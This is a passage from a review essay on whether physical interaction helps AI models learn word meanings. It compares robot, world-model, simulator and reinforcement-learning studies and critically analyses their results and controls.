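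The robot tasks could not settle this. The four tasks were to put a spoon on a towel, put a carrot on a plate, put an eggplant in a basket, and stack one block on another. None required a different kind of action, such as pushing the carrot or turning the spoon over, so a robot that ignored verbs and always placed one object on or in another could have succeeded at all of them.

### Comparing the two studies

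Both studies find that the results of actions show much of what distinguishes common verbs. When Ma and colleagues changed what a network had to predict, result verbs benefited more clearly than manner verbs. Li and colleagues varied the evidence given to a classifier, which identified verbs better from the first and last frames than from the movement. Adding movement helped the classifier slightly, which is compatible with Ma and colleagues' results for manner verbs. However, their network never received movement records, so they did not test whether these would have helped it.

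Another difference is that Ma and colleagues use the outcomes of actions to improve word learning, while Li and colleagues mainly use words to improve the representation of actions. SALT's success is evidence that language can help a robot move, but it is little evidence on whether moving helps a model understand language.

Neither study tests language understanding beyond its own task. Ma and colleagues come closest by testing unfamiliar verb–noun pairs, but the network still names the action in two pictures, as it did in training. They did not test whether it could tell that a filled glass is heavier than an empty one, or test it on text without pictures. Padovani and colleagues also caution that surprisal shows when a model predicts a word reliably, but not which cues it uses. A network could learn that "slice" often precedes "banana" and have a lower surprisal for "banana" without learning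 anything about slicing. The swapped-outcome test reduces this concern for Ma and colleagues' network, because the preceding words stay the same while the picture changes.

Li and colleagues tested their VLA on language only through its ability to complete the four tasks. They found that a classifier could identify verbs more accurately from the VLA's internal representations of SALT tokens than from those of the other tokens. But this information about verbs may not affect what the robot does.

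Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with nouns in *Encoded but Not in Control*. Like Xie and Alanwar, they kept the scene the same and changed the instruction, here to name a different object. In simulation, four models still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials, even though a simple classifier could accurately recover the newly requested object from their internal states. Two of the models had also learned to predict how the scene would look next, but they were no more likely than the others to follow the new instruction. Learning to predict outcomes, as Ma and colleagues' network does, is therefore not enough to make a robot act on the words it receives.

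A comparable test for verbs would keep the objects and scene the same and change only the verb, for instance from "push the can" to "lift the can". Verbs such as "wipe" and "scrub" would be harder to tell apart. Both can leave a table equally clean, and the hand may follow much the same path, but people usually press harder when they scrub. A learner would need force measurements to detect that difference directly, and neither Ma and colleagues' pictures nor Li and colleagues' movement records include them.

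## Robots that learn words and actions together

A VLA learns a good deal about "push" and "red" from text and pictures before it ever moves a robot, so it is hard to tell what acting adds. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small networks that start without any language and learn a few words while they learn to move. These networks learn far less than a language model does, but everything they learn about a word must come from the experiment.

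The main test is compositional generalization, which means handling new combinations of familiar words. For example, a robot might practise "push red" and "grasp blue" and then be told to "grasp red". A robot that had memorised one movement for each whole command would fail. In 2020, Felix Hill and colleagues found that agents in simulated environments handled new combinations better when training included more words and objects, when the agents had a first-person view, and when the images varied more.

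### Stacking coloured blocks

In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on recordings of a real robot arm handling cubes of five colours. Eight verb phrases covered grasping a cube, moving it in one of four directions, and putting it on a green, blue or yellow cube, which made 40 combinations of verb phrase and colour.

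One part of the network predicts the camera picture, another predicts the angles of the arm's joints, and a third predicts the words of the command. A fourth part combines vision and joint angles. The language part produces each sentence from a short list of numbers, and the fourth part produces a second list from the pictures and movements. Training pulls the first list towards the second, so sentence and movement come to share a compact code. To plan a movement, the network adjusts its internal values until they fit the command, then uses the joint angles it predicts as the plan.

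*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), a later study from the same laboratory, varied both the number of possible combinations (9, 15, 30 or 40) and the share used in training. When training covered about 80% of the combinations, the network succeeded in 57% of tests on the untrained combinations in the smallest set, which had only two, and 71% in the largest. Training on 60% still worked well in the two larger sets, but training on 40% worked badly in every set.

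The shared code suggests why variety helped. In the larger sets, the codes for the actions formed much the same pattern for every colour, with stacking at one end, moving at the other and grasping in between, so the network could extend the pattern to place an untrained combination. In the smaller sets, the pattern differed from colour to colour, which left less to extend. When the network failed, it usually got either the action or the cube wrong, but not both.

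Some of this success came from how the network processed images, not from linking words to movement. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues had built in visual attention and two memories for images, which help separate the moving cube from its background. When they removed all of these and retrained the network, its error in predicting images for new combinations rose from 0.025 to 0.096.

The network learned by copying recordings, and none of its own movements had consequences, although the title includes the word "interactive". No robot carried out the plans in the tests either; the researchers compared the predicted pictures and joint angles with recordings of the correct movement. They warn that a real arm might do worse, since an error of one pixel in the small camera image can put the gripper several centimetres off.

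### A robot that finds its own movements

Tinker and colleagues used a simulated robot that had to discover how to carry out each command. It resembles a truck crane, with two wheels it can drive separately and an arm that swings sideways and up and down. Its camera records colour and distance at only 16 by 16 pixels. The robot also has 16 touch sensors and receives the angles and speeds of its arm joints.

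Each trial begins with two objects, such as a magenta dumbbell and a green pole, in random positions. At every step, the robot receives a command made of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "push left magenta dumbbell". The six verbs have exact criteria. To "watch" an object, the robot, whose body is a cube 2 metres wide, must face it from 6 to 10 metres away for six steps in a row. To "push left", it must shift the object more than 0.2 metres to its left while its wheels turn slowly, so it has to use its arm.

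The tutor is a program that sends words to the robot as symbols, not sound. Besides issuing the command, the tutor gives feedback whenever the robot achieves any of the possible goals. If the command is "watch red pillar" and the robot pushes a green pole forward, the feedback is "push forward green pole". A failed trial can therefore still provide a correct description of something the robot did. Only achieving the commanded goal earns the task reward and ends the trial early; otherwise the trial ends after 30 steps. The network then trains on 32 saved trials before the next trial begins.

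#### Prediction and curiosity

Part of the network, called the forward model, learns to predict the next picture, touches, joint readings and words of feedback. Other parts choose movements and estimate how much reward will follow. The reward at each step has three terms:

r + η·D_KL[q‖p] + α·H

The first term, r, is the reward for completing the command. The researchers call the middle term curiosity. The last term, H, is larger when the robot chooses its movements more randomly, which keeps it trying different things. The constants η and α set the weights of the last two terms.

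The forward model holds a probability distribution over hidden variables that describe the robot's situation. This distribution is p before a new sensation arrives and q after. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the sensation changed the distribution. For example, if there is one hidden variable and both p and q are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, D_KL is 0 when their averages are the same and 2 when their averages differ by 2.

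This differs slightly from rewarding prediction errors. A flickering light may be impossible to predict, but if it carries no information about what will happen next, it should change the forward model's description very little. Rewards of this general kind predate the Okinawa work. *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* describes a robot that selected experiences by how much they might reduce its uncertainty.

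The reward favours movements that cause large revisions by the forward model, but these revisions shrink with training. Once the robot has knocked over enough poles to predict the result, knocking over another earns little reward. In *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a statement from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, Tinker describes robots that kept knocking objects over midway through training, although no command called for it.

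### Learning with and without curiosity

Six verbs, six colours and five shapes give 180 possible commands. Tinker and colleagues trained ten robots for 60,000 trials each on 60 of these commands, then tested them on the other 120. The robots succeeded 85.1% of the time on average. Robots without the curiosity term succeeded 41% of the time, but reached 80.8% after another 60,000 trials. Curiosity thus roughly halved the training needed, though robots could learn the skill without it. Because both groups acted, the comparison only partly supports the claim that acting can speed up learning. It shows that robots learn faster with some ways of choosing movements than with others.

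A third group of robots had curiosity about sight, touch and the arm, but not about the tutor's feedback. They did better than robots without curiosity and worse than robots with full curiosity, which also rewards actions that prompt informative words from the tutor. Part of the gain therefore came from seeking out language.

The forward model may matter as much as curiosity does. Tinker and colleagues also trained a standard reinforcement-learning network that had a memory but neither a forward model nor curiosity. It almost never succeeded with all six verbs. With only "watch", "be near" and "push forward", it reached about 59% on commands it had not been trained on. The two designs differ in size and other details, and the researchers say they did not set out to prove theirs superior. Still, the gain from nearly zero to 41% with the forward model is about as large as the gain from 41%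 to 85% with curiosity added. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that predicting the outcomes of actions helps a network learn verbs.

The robots mastered trained commands well before they could handle new ones, which suggests that they first learned commands as wholes. Halfway through training, the pattern formed by the network's codes for the verbs still differed from colour to colour. By the end, it was nearly the same for every colour, as it had been with the blocks. The researchers also expected the robots to learn simple actions before complex ones, but the evidence is mixed. "Push left" and "push right" developed slowest, while the other four verbs showed no clear order.

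The forward model had improved too. In one demonstration, the researchers let a robot observe only the first moment of a trial, then fed it its own predictions in place of real sensations. After full training, it still touched the top of a yellow pillar. Halfway through training, the same robot had wandered about and predicted an object that wasn't there.

### Why a larger vocabulary helped

Tinker and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer words, again training on a third of the commands. Robots did about equally well on trained commands whatever the vocabulary size, but their performance on new commands varied. The table includes the average number of trained commands containing each word, which can be calculated from the other figures.

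| Verbs, colours, shapes | Possible commands | Trained commands | Trained commands per word | Success on new commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 5 | 180 | 60 | 10.6 | 85% |
| 5, 5, 3 | 75 | 25 | 5.8 | about 50% |
| 4, 4, 3 | 48 | 16 | 4.4 | 29% |

(The middle figure comes from an earlier version of the paper. For the smallest vocabulary, the paper's results section gives 29% and its discussion "near 25%", which is also the figure OIST uses.)

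The number of possible commands grows much faster than the number of words: in the largest vocabulary, 17 words make 180 commands. The researchers suggest that the number of examples a learner needs may grow with the number of words rather than the number of commands. If so, a third of the commands provides more examples relative to what the learner needs when the vocabulary is large than when it is small, and a larger vocabulary may not make learning harder.

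The experiment cannot separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of the number of contexts in which the robot met each word. OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, a statement about the block-stacking study, emphasises that the network learned a word better when it met the word in more contexts. Training robots on 40 of the 48 commands in the smallest vocabulary would test this, because each word would then appear in about as many trained commands as in the largest. Practice also differed. If the trials were spread evenly, each trained command got about 1,000 trials with the largest vocabulary and 3,750 with the smallest, and the extra practice may have encouraged memorising.

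The choice of verbs explains little of the drop. "Push left" and "push right" make up half of the four verbs in the smallest vocabulary but only a third of the six in the largest. The robots averaged 85% on the six verbs, so even if they had performed the other four perfectly, they would have succeeded at least 55% of the time on these two. With the same success rate for each verb, the average for the smallest vocabulary would still be at least about 78%.

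#### Could a robot ignore one of the words?

Another weakness of the 85% figure is that each trial contains only two objects, which usually differ in both colour and shape because the second object's are random. A robot that followed the verb and the colour but ignored the shape would still choose the right object about 93% of the time, or about 91% if it followed the shape and ignored the colour. A robot that began with the wrong object might also have time to try the other within its 30 steps.

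A high average therefore doesn't establish that the robots used all three words. Tinker and colleagues report success separately for each verb, but not for trials where the two objects shared a colour or a shape. Their analysis of the network's codes averages over the shapes, so it can't establish this either. Trials with a magenta pillar beside a magenta pole would show whether "pillar" had any effect.

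### Commands that break the pattern

Children learning English often say "went" correctly, then switch to "goed" after picking up the regular past tense, and later return to "went". Their accuracy on such words falls and then recovers in a U-shaped curve. Tinker and colleagues looked for the same curve by swapping the meanings of two commands. After the swap, the robot earned a reward for "watch magenta pillar" only if it went near the green pole, and for "be near green pole" only if it watched the magenta pillar.

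Nine of ten robots improved on the swapped commands at first, then got worse, then improved again. None of the ten robots trained without the swap showed such a dip on these two commands. One robot's codes fit the usual explanation, which is that the learner extends a rule to its exceptions. Midway through training, its code for "watch magenta pillar" was close to the codes for the other "watch" commands. By the end, it was close to the codes for the "be near" commands, which matched its new meaning.

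Recovery varied across robots, with final success on the swapped commands averaging 51% and ranging from 5% to 90%, compared with 83% on trained commands overall. The U-shaped curve is also weak evidence that a body matters, because David Rumelhart and James McClelland reported U-shaped learning in 1986 in a network that learned English past tenses and had no body. Both networks had to learn a general rule and a few exceptions to it.

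### Spatial structure without words

In both Okinawa studies, words accompanied the movements throughout training, so some of the order in the networks' codes may come from the sentences. Fang (2026) used no words in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*. An agent moved at random around an empty room on a simulated grid, with a view of 7 by 7 squares. A network compressed each view into 32 numbers and learned to predict the next 32 from the current ones and the agent's action. A network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change is called a world model.

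After 100,000 steps, a simple classifier given the 32 numbers was right 64.7% of the time about which of four directions the agent faced, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right 54.7% of the time with an untrained network of the same design, so about three-quarters of the gain over guessing came from the design alone. Training mattered more for position. Fang measured the correlation between how similar two codes were and how close together the two places were. It rose from 0.029 without training to 0.144 with it, which is still weak.

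The training method also lets the network reduce its error by making all its codes alike, because it predicts those codes and not the actual views. The average distance between codes shrank by 93% during training. When Fang strengthened a term that pulls the codes towards a standard distribution, the codes became identical and the classifier fell to 26.8%. Prediction and direction were lost together. Fang interprets this as a sign that both depend on the geometry of the room, but concedes that both may only need codes that carry some information.

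An attempt in a set of four rooms failed because the agent, moving at random, seldom got through the narrow doorways and spent less than 3% of its steps outside the first room. Its accuracy on direction never passed 30%. A curiosity reward, given for unfamiliar sensations, might have led it to go through the doors more often.

The "semantic" structure in the title is position and direction. This structure might make it easier for a network to learn "near" or "left" later, but Fang did not test this by adding words.

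### Seventeen words and no rival learner

Tinker and colleagues contrast infants, who learn from little experience, with language models that need billions of words. Their own robots met few combinations but practised them extensively. Over 60,000 trials of up to 30 steps each, a robot could receive a command as many as 1.8 million times while learning 17 words. The tutor also named the robot's achievements immediately and without mistakes, which no parent does. Tani, who heads the laboratory, says in the OIST statement that the robots "are not thinking like children". In the same statement, Tinker says that curious robots reach "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language" in half the time. The experiment supports the claim about time, but following three-word commands with two objects in view is not enough to establish understanding.

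No model trained on text was given the same test. A network that had only the command sentences would be like Bender and Koller's octopus, unable to pick out the magenta object. A fairer comparison would be with a language model that received written descriptions of the objects' positions, colours and shapes and chose the wheel and arm movements. Another would be with the same robot using word representations from a language model. If that robot needed far fewer trials, some of what the original had to learn by acting could be learned from text. OIST says that comparing the block-stacking network's effectiveness with that of language models would not be meaningful, because the two serve different purposes. That is reasonable for a study of how children might learn, but it leaves open whether the network learned anything about words by acting that it could not have learned from text.

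A passive control would be easier to arrange. The robots already learn from saved trials, so a second network could train on trials that a different robot chose. If it generalised as well as the first, that would suggest curiosity helps because it produces better training trials, not because the learner carries them out itself.

None of the 17 words describes a hidden property. The camera shows colour and shape, and the touch sensors record how long contact lasted but not how hard it was. The adjectives "heavy" and "light" would be more demanding, because if the arena held two red pillars of different weights, the robot would have to push at least one to find out which the command meant.

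## Training language models on simulated physical experience

The Okinawa robots learned their 17 words from scratch. A language model has already learned how people use such words, so the question is what physical experience would add. Simulators, programs that calculate what happens when an agent moves things, can supply that experience cheaply and in large amounts.

Researchers have used simulators in three ways. Some train a separate network to predict what actions do and then attach a language model to it. Others describe simulated activity in text and fine-tune a language model on the descriptions. A third group lets the model choose actions and learn from reward. The model itself interacts with the simulator only in the third approach. In the other two, it learns from records of a script's actions.

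### A physics network with language attached

*PIGLeT* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on what 20 actions do to 125 kinds of household object in THOR, a simulated house. The simulator describes each object by 42 attributes, such as its size, temperature and whether it is broken. A scripted agent carried out randomly chosen tasks, and the researchers kept 280,000 steps in which at least one object changed. The network learned to predict objects' attributes after an action from the action and their attributes before it, for example that a thrown glass cup breaks and a plastic one doesn't.

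People described 2,000 further steps in English, but the system needed only 500 of these descriptions for training. A language model learned from them to turn sentences such as "The robot throws the vase" into a form that the physics network could use. The combined system correctly predicted the results of actions described in English more than 80% of the time, beating T5-11B, a text model about 100 times larger, by over 10 percentage points. It could also handle objects that none of the 500 training descriptions mentioned.

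Zellers and colleagues cite Held and Hein's kittens as a reason to learn through interaction, but their own network was closer to the kitten carried in a gondola, because it chose none of the 280,000 actions. *PIGLeT* is therefore early evidence that records of actions and outcomes help, but not that the learner has to act. The benefit of these records fits the later finding that predicting outcomes helps a network learn verbs.

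The result also doesn't show that the records had to be physical. The network received attribute names and values, not images or forces, and a program could have written the same 280,000 records as sentences. The margin over T5-11B would measure the benefit of a separate physics network only if T5-11B had also been trained on those sentences.

### Housework written up as text

In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) gave language models sentences describing simulated activity. They used VirtualHome, a simulated household in which an agent performs steps such as "grab apple". For activities with a goal, such as setting a table, a search program tried different sequences of steps. It added 2 points for a step that achieved part of the goal and subtracted 0.1 for every step, so it favoured short plans. In other sessions, one or more agents acted at random while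 the simulator tracked where every object went.

The researchers turned these records into four kinds of exercise: writing a plan for an activity, naming the activity from a plan, counting the objects in a place, and listing the rooms an object had passed through. They then fine-tuned two models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, on the answers. Across 18 tests, scores rose by an average of 64.28% relative to the original models. GPT-J's accuracy at counting rose from 30.4% to 67.0%, and its score for tracking objects rose from 33.9 to 98.7 out of 100. ChatGPT at the time scored 59.5 on object tracking.

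#### Protecting what the model already knew

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of exercises can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. Xiang and colleagues reduced it with a penalty called elastic weight consolidation (EWC):

L = L_new + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the household exercises, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, and θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning. Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old abilities depend on that weight. The researchers calculated it by measuring how steeply the loss on ordinary text changes with the weight, squaring that slope and averaging over many examples. Moving a weight with an F of 5 adds 50 times as much to the penalty as moving a weight with an F of 0.1 by the same amount. Training therefore mostly changes weights that the old abilities depend on less. The constant λ sets how strongly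 the penalty counts relative to the loss on the new exercises.

They combined EWC with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to add to them. The correction is the product of two small matrices, which restricts the form it can take. EWC then penalizes the size of the correction.

To check for forgetting, the researchers measured perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so lower is better. The table gives the results for GPT-Neo.

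| Fine-tuning method | Perplexity | Tracking objects | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.120 | 30.8 | 22.7 |
| EWC alone | 4.995 | 96.0 | 55.7 |
| LoRA alone | 4.360 | 87.3 | 27.8 |
| EWC and LoRA | 4.193 | 85.9 | 28.9 |

The combined method preserved the old knowledge best, but GPT-Neo learned to count far better with EWC alone. The tradeoff was much smaller for the larger GPT-J. The combined method more than doubled its counting score and raised its perplexity only from 3.443 to 3.537, or about 0.04 bits per word or word fragment. A later version of *Language Models Meet World Models* adds two models with 13 billion weights, whose perplexity also rose only modestly.

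#### What carried over from one exercise to another

Xiang and colleagues also retrained GPT-Neo four times, leaving out one kind of exercise each time. Without the tracking exercises, its tracking score was 29.9, slightly below the 30.8 it had before any fine-tuning. Without the planning exercises, its planning score fell from 21.3 to 14.5, and without practice at naming activities, its score for that fell from 69.2 to 48.6. Counting, however, improved more without the counting exercises than with them. For the other three skills, training on the remaining exercises in the same simulated house did not help and sometimes did harm.

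The fine-tuned models improved on some tests that were not among the exercises, including most of a selection from bAbI, an older set of short stories with questions. But a bAbI question such as "where was the apple before the kitchen?" is close to the tracking exercises and doesn't require any physics. A short program that kept a list of who was holding what could write similar stories without simulating a house. The gains show that a model can learn a good deal from written records of events, which counts against the idea that it has to take part in them.

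### Learning from reward in a world of text

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) trained a language model by having it act in a simulated environment. Their method, GLAM, placed Flan-T5, a model with 780 million weights, in a text version of BabyAI, the grid world that Milano and Nolfi later used. At each step, the model received the goal, a description of what lay ahead and a list of commands such as "turn left" and "go forward". It was more likely to choose a command if it assigned a higher probability to the command's words. The model learned from a reward for reaching the goal.

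Flan-T5 succeeded in 80% of tasks after 250,000 steps. The same network, with none of its language training except the word vectors, was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. Flan-T5 needed far less practice because it had already learned something about keys and doors from text. This part of the study therefore shows that training on text helps a model learn to act, rather than the reverse.

Carta and colleagues also compared GLAM with passive learning. On the simplest task, going to a named object, one model practiced for 400,000 steps, while two others were each trained to copy 400,000 recorded steps. One set of recordings came from a model already trained with GLAM, and the other came from a scripted bot that never failed.

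| Training | Usual object names | Invented object names |
|---|---|---|
| Own practice with reward | 82% | 74% |
| Copying the trained model | 69% | 70% |
| Copying the bot | 73% | 63% |

The model that practised did best in both columns, but the margins of error for the copying models were 7 or 8 points, so some of these differences are uncertain. The copying models also learned from competent agents, whose recordings contain few mistakes and so give a model few examples of how to recover from its own. The comparison lacks a passive model that receives the active learner's whole history, including its early mistakes and the rewards that followed.

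Other tests checked whether the trained model had learned what the command words mean. When the researchers replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success fell to 12%, a drop of 87% from its usual level. Before training the figure had been 1%, so some of the skill carried over. In French, the model reached a named object only 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random movement, although Flan-T5 can translate simple sentences. Training had mostly taught the model to use particular strings of words, whereas a person who learned "go forward" by walking would also understand "move ahead".

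### Block towers, with and without interaction

In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) more thoroughly compare learning from reward with learning from correct answers. Interaction gave no reliable advantage, although they had expected it to help.

The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B received pictures of simulated towers of coloured blocks. In one set of pictures, the top block sat too far to one side, and the model either judged whether the tower was stable or gave the distance to move the block left or right. In another set, a loose block lay on the floor beside a tower, and the model gave either the sideways distance or both the sideways and upward distances needed to put it on top. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the four tasks on 10,000 pictures and tested it on 10,000 others.

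The interactive models gave 16 answers to each picture, and a program scored every answer. For the tasks that involved moving a block, a stable tower earned 20·e^(−d²), where d is the block's distance from the best position, and an unstable one earned zero or less. Training then compared each answer with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If eight answers earn 1 point and eight earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each good answer has an advantage of 1 and each bad one has an advantage of −1. Training makes the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely. The non-interactive models learned by supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers for the same pictures.

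Both kinds of model mastered the tasks they practised but did much worse on closely related ones. The table gives average rewards. Guessing whether a tower is stable would earn 0.5.

| Trained to | Tested on | Reward | Correct answers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | The same task | 0.943 | 0.969 | 1 |
| Move the top block | The same task | 19.999 | 20 | 20 |
| Move the top block | Judging stability | 0.788 | 0.624 | 1 |
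| Judge stability | Moving the top block | 10.626 | 12.170 | 20 |
| Move the top block | Moving the floor block sideways | −0.152 | −0.256 | 20 |
| Move the floor block sideways and up | Moving it sideways only | 5.396 | 19.316 | 20 |

The fifth row is the most surprising, because models with a nearly perfect score on one task scored below zero on the other. Both tasks require the model to choose a distance to the left or right that will centre a block, and they differ mainly in how far the block has to move. The middling scores in the fourth row may not reflect transfer at all, because a model that barely moves the block still earns a reward whenever the tower was already stable.

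The third row is the most relevant to language. The instructions for moving the top block specify a "stable" tower, so the model practised with this word 10,000 times and learned to produce stable towers almost every time. When asked whether a tower was stable, it answered correctly 79% of the time after learning from reward and 62% after learning from correct answers. Practice improved the model's use of the word, but much less than it improved its ability to produce stable towers.

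#### Does the third row favour interaction?

The study's best evidence for interaction is the gap between 0.788 for the interactive model and 0.624 for the model trained on correct answers. (The paper's running text gives 0.624 for both, but both of its tables give 0.788 for the interactive one.) This advantage did not replicate in other models. With the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL, only the model trained on correct answers showed some transfer to judging stability. With the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, neither training method produced transfer.

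Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also tested whether the older model had learned something useful that it couldn't yet express. They took versions trained to move the top block and gave them 100 steps of supervised training on stability. Versions that had first learned from correct answers reached 78 to 84%, and those that had learned from reward reached 59 to 75%. All did better than a model without the earlier training, so moving blocks had taught them something about stability, but interaction had not taught them more. (The extra training was itself supervised, which may have suited the models that had already learned that way.)

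On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, the two models trained to judge stability scored 60% and 59%, below the human average. Interaction again made no visible difference.

#### Information the models had but did not use

The model failed even though it had the information it needed. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its internal activity, and these predicted both the tower's stability and the top block's displacement with high accuracy. Their accuracy was high before any fine-tuning, and neither kind of training changed it much. The researchers suspect that a few pixels along the middle of the picture reveal the answer, so the classifiers may not have found anything that amounts to a concept of stability. Still, the model did not apply the available information to the new question, much as Jiang and colleagues' robots did not act on an object name that a classifier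 could recover from their internal states.

Another test closely matches the problem of compositional generalization. The researchers trained the older model first to move the floor block sideways and then to judge pictures of towers with a displaced top block, so it had practised both tasks but never combined them. It failed when asked to move the top block.

Interaction did have one advantage in that test. The model that learned from reward could still do the first task after learning the second, although it often put its answers in the wrong format. The model trained on correct answers quickly lost the first skill. Mixing the two tasks during training also largely prevented this loss, but interaction may reduce forgetting when a model learns tasks one after another.

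#### How much interaction there was

The study is a strong test of learning from reward versus learning from correct answers, but a weaker test of interaction as children experience it. The model answered once and received only a numerical score, without seeing the tower fall. A child whose tower collapses can see which way it fell and try again.

The researchers tried to address this with a version that showed the model a picture, a move, the resulting picture, another move and its result before the model made its own move. The model learned this task well but could not then do the one-picture version. Even in this new version, the example moves were supplied to the model, so it had no chance to test an idea of its own.

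The passive control was not an exact match either. The supervised model received the right answer to every picture, while the interactive model had to discover it through up to 160,000 scored attempts. A closer control would receive another model's attempts and their scores. The results suggest that a reward after a single move gave these models no general understanding of stability that they could not also get from correct answers. Longer exchanges might still provide such understanding. The models were also fairly small, and the researchers trained only LoRA-style additions to them.

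### More worlds to learn from

A model trained on one task with one set of blocks is unlikely to learn anything general. Two other studies report more transfer in models trained on more varied experience.

For *IPR-1*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 video games, mostly old console titles, and recorded people playing each one for four minutes. From these recordings, a network learned a codebook of actions, so that "jump" could have a similar code in different games even if different buttons produced it. A second network learned to predict what would follow each action and how much reward it would bring. A VLM then proposed sequences of actions, the second network predicted their results, and reinforcement learning trained the VLM to favour the sequences with the highest predicted rewards.

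The researchers kept 50 games out of training and varied the number of games used to train the full system. Training on more games made the system better at staying alive, reaching unfamiliar situations and achieving goals in the 50 new games. This is evidence that variety in training helps, but it doesn't show how much acting in the games contributed, because the system also learned from recordings of people and from imagined outcomes.

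The better evidence for acting is a comparison on 200 games chosen to represent the collection, scored so that random play gets 0 and a person gets 1. The full system averaged 0.49 at achieving goals and 0.25 at staying alive, while a VLM of the same size that only copied human play averaged 0.37 and 0.10. But the full system also had the action codebook and the network that predicts outcomes, so acting was not the only difference. In a separate comparison using the same VLM, copying barely changed performance on either measure, whereas reinforcement learning without predicted outcomes improved both. Zhang and colleagues attribute copying's poor results to low-quality demonstrations, which would make it a weak baseline.

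#### Two puzzles and four new games

Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPRL*, trained a model in just two environments but tested it on tasks less like its training. In one environment, the model places a ball so that a chain of collisions brings two objects together. In the other, it chooses when to trigger a series of events that drop red balls into an abyss. The test used four games the model had never practised: pool, *Angry Birds*, *Cut the Rope* and Kinetix, in which the player controls motors and thrusters. After a failed attempt, the model could use a record of it in the next one, so it kept learning during the test without changing its weights.

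The study includes comparisons with random play and with a model that copied stronger models' successful solutions. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with up to 15 attempts allowed at pool.

| Model | Kinetix | Pool | *Angry Birds* | *Cut the Rope* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 21.4 | 48.0 | 17.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained on the puzzles | 13.5 | 26.5 | 20.6 | 9.1 |
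| Trained by copying | 15.1 | 67.0 | 41.2 | 16.6 |
| Trained by reward | 19.2 | 69.0 | 45.6 | 17.1 |

Averaged over the four games, copying raised the original model's success by about 17.5 percentage points, and learning from reward raised it by only 2.8 points more. Even that small difference may not be due to acting alone, because reward training kept the model close to a version that had already learned by copying. In the two training environments, reward made almost no difference to the collision puzzle but raised success on the timing puzzle from 63% to 90%.

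The transfer is also less impressive in places than the abstract suggests. Random actions beat every version of the trained model at Kinetix. At pool, the reward-trained model never succeeded on its first attempt, and random play solved nearly half the problems when given 15 attempts. The actions in pool are a few choices of speed and spin, so much of the success there probably comes from trying different ones. The gains on *Angry Birds* are harder to explain this way.

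Xu and colleagues also compared two ways of copying. Some models copied only solutions that had worked the first time, while others copied an equal number of records that often included several failures before a success. On the timing puzzle, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on first-time successes solved 36% on the first attempt and the same share after ten attempts. The model trained on records with failures went from 12% to 50%. Neither model had acted during training, so a model can evidently learn to use its own mistakes by copying records of others' mistakes. This supports the suspicion that GLAM's copying models were at a disadvantage because their teachers were too good.

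#### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things.

| Study | Training worlds | Distance to the new test | Benefit of reward over copying on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carta and colleagues | One text grid | Same task, invented names | 4 to 11 points |
| Schulze Buschoff and colleagues | One block task at a time | Same blocks, another question or movement | None that was consistent |
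| Zhang and colleagues | Up to several hundred games | Other games, same three aims | Not part of the transfer test |
| Xu and colleagues | Two puzzle environments | Four different games | About 3 points on average |

Variety in training explains only part of the pattern. Xu and colleagues' reward-trained model did better on all four new games after training on both puzzles than after training on either alone, and Tinker and colleagues' robots handled new commands better when they had practised with more words. But Schulze Buschoff and colleagues' model failed to combine two tasks it had practised. Two environments were enough for Xu and colleagues because they gave their model many attempts at test time, and a model that can try again needs less general knowledge than one that has to be right the first time.

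A better experiment would combine the strengths of these studies. One model would learn from reward in several hundred games. A second model, the passive control, would learn from the full record of the first model's play, including its failures. Both would get the same number of attempts at new games.

Even if the active model clearly did better, that would not show whether interaction had improved its understanding of words. Playing *Angry Birds* well requires some grasp of weight and force, but nobody asked the model, before or after training, whether the stone block was heavier than the wooden one. None of these simulators let the model feel an object's weight, either. In the block study, all the objects were cubes and the picture contained everything needed to solve the task, so the study did not test the hidden properties that are the strongest argument for interaction.

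### Calling a simulator while answering

A model can also use a simulator without learning from it. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, *Mind's Eye*, a 2022 system, has a language model run a physics engine to answer physics questions. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to run the engine again next time. Learning from experience would instead build the physics into the model.

*SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao et al., 2025) applies the idea to a real robot. The system reconstructs the shape and position of each object from a single image with colour and depth, and builds a simulation of the scene. A VLM proposes several sequences of movements, the simulator runs them, and the VLM receives pictures and measurements of the results. In one task, the robot had to push a carton into line with others without knocking it over. The first three proposals all failed in simulation because the carton fell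 or moved too little or too far. The VLM used these failures to work out a better push, which the real robot carried out successfully. Across seven tasks, the system did better than existing general-purpose robot models, with no extra training.

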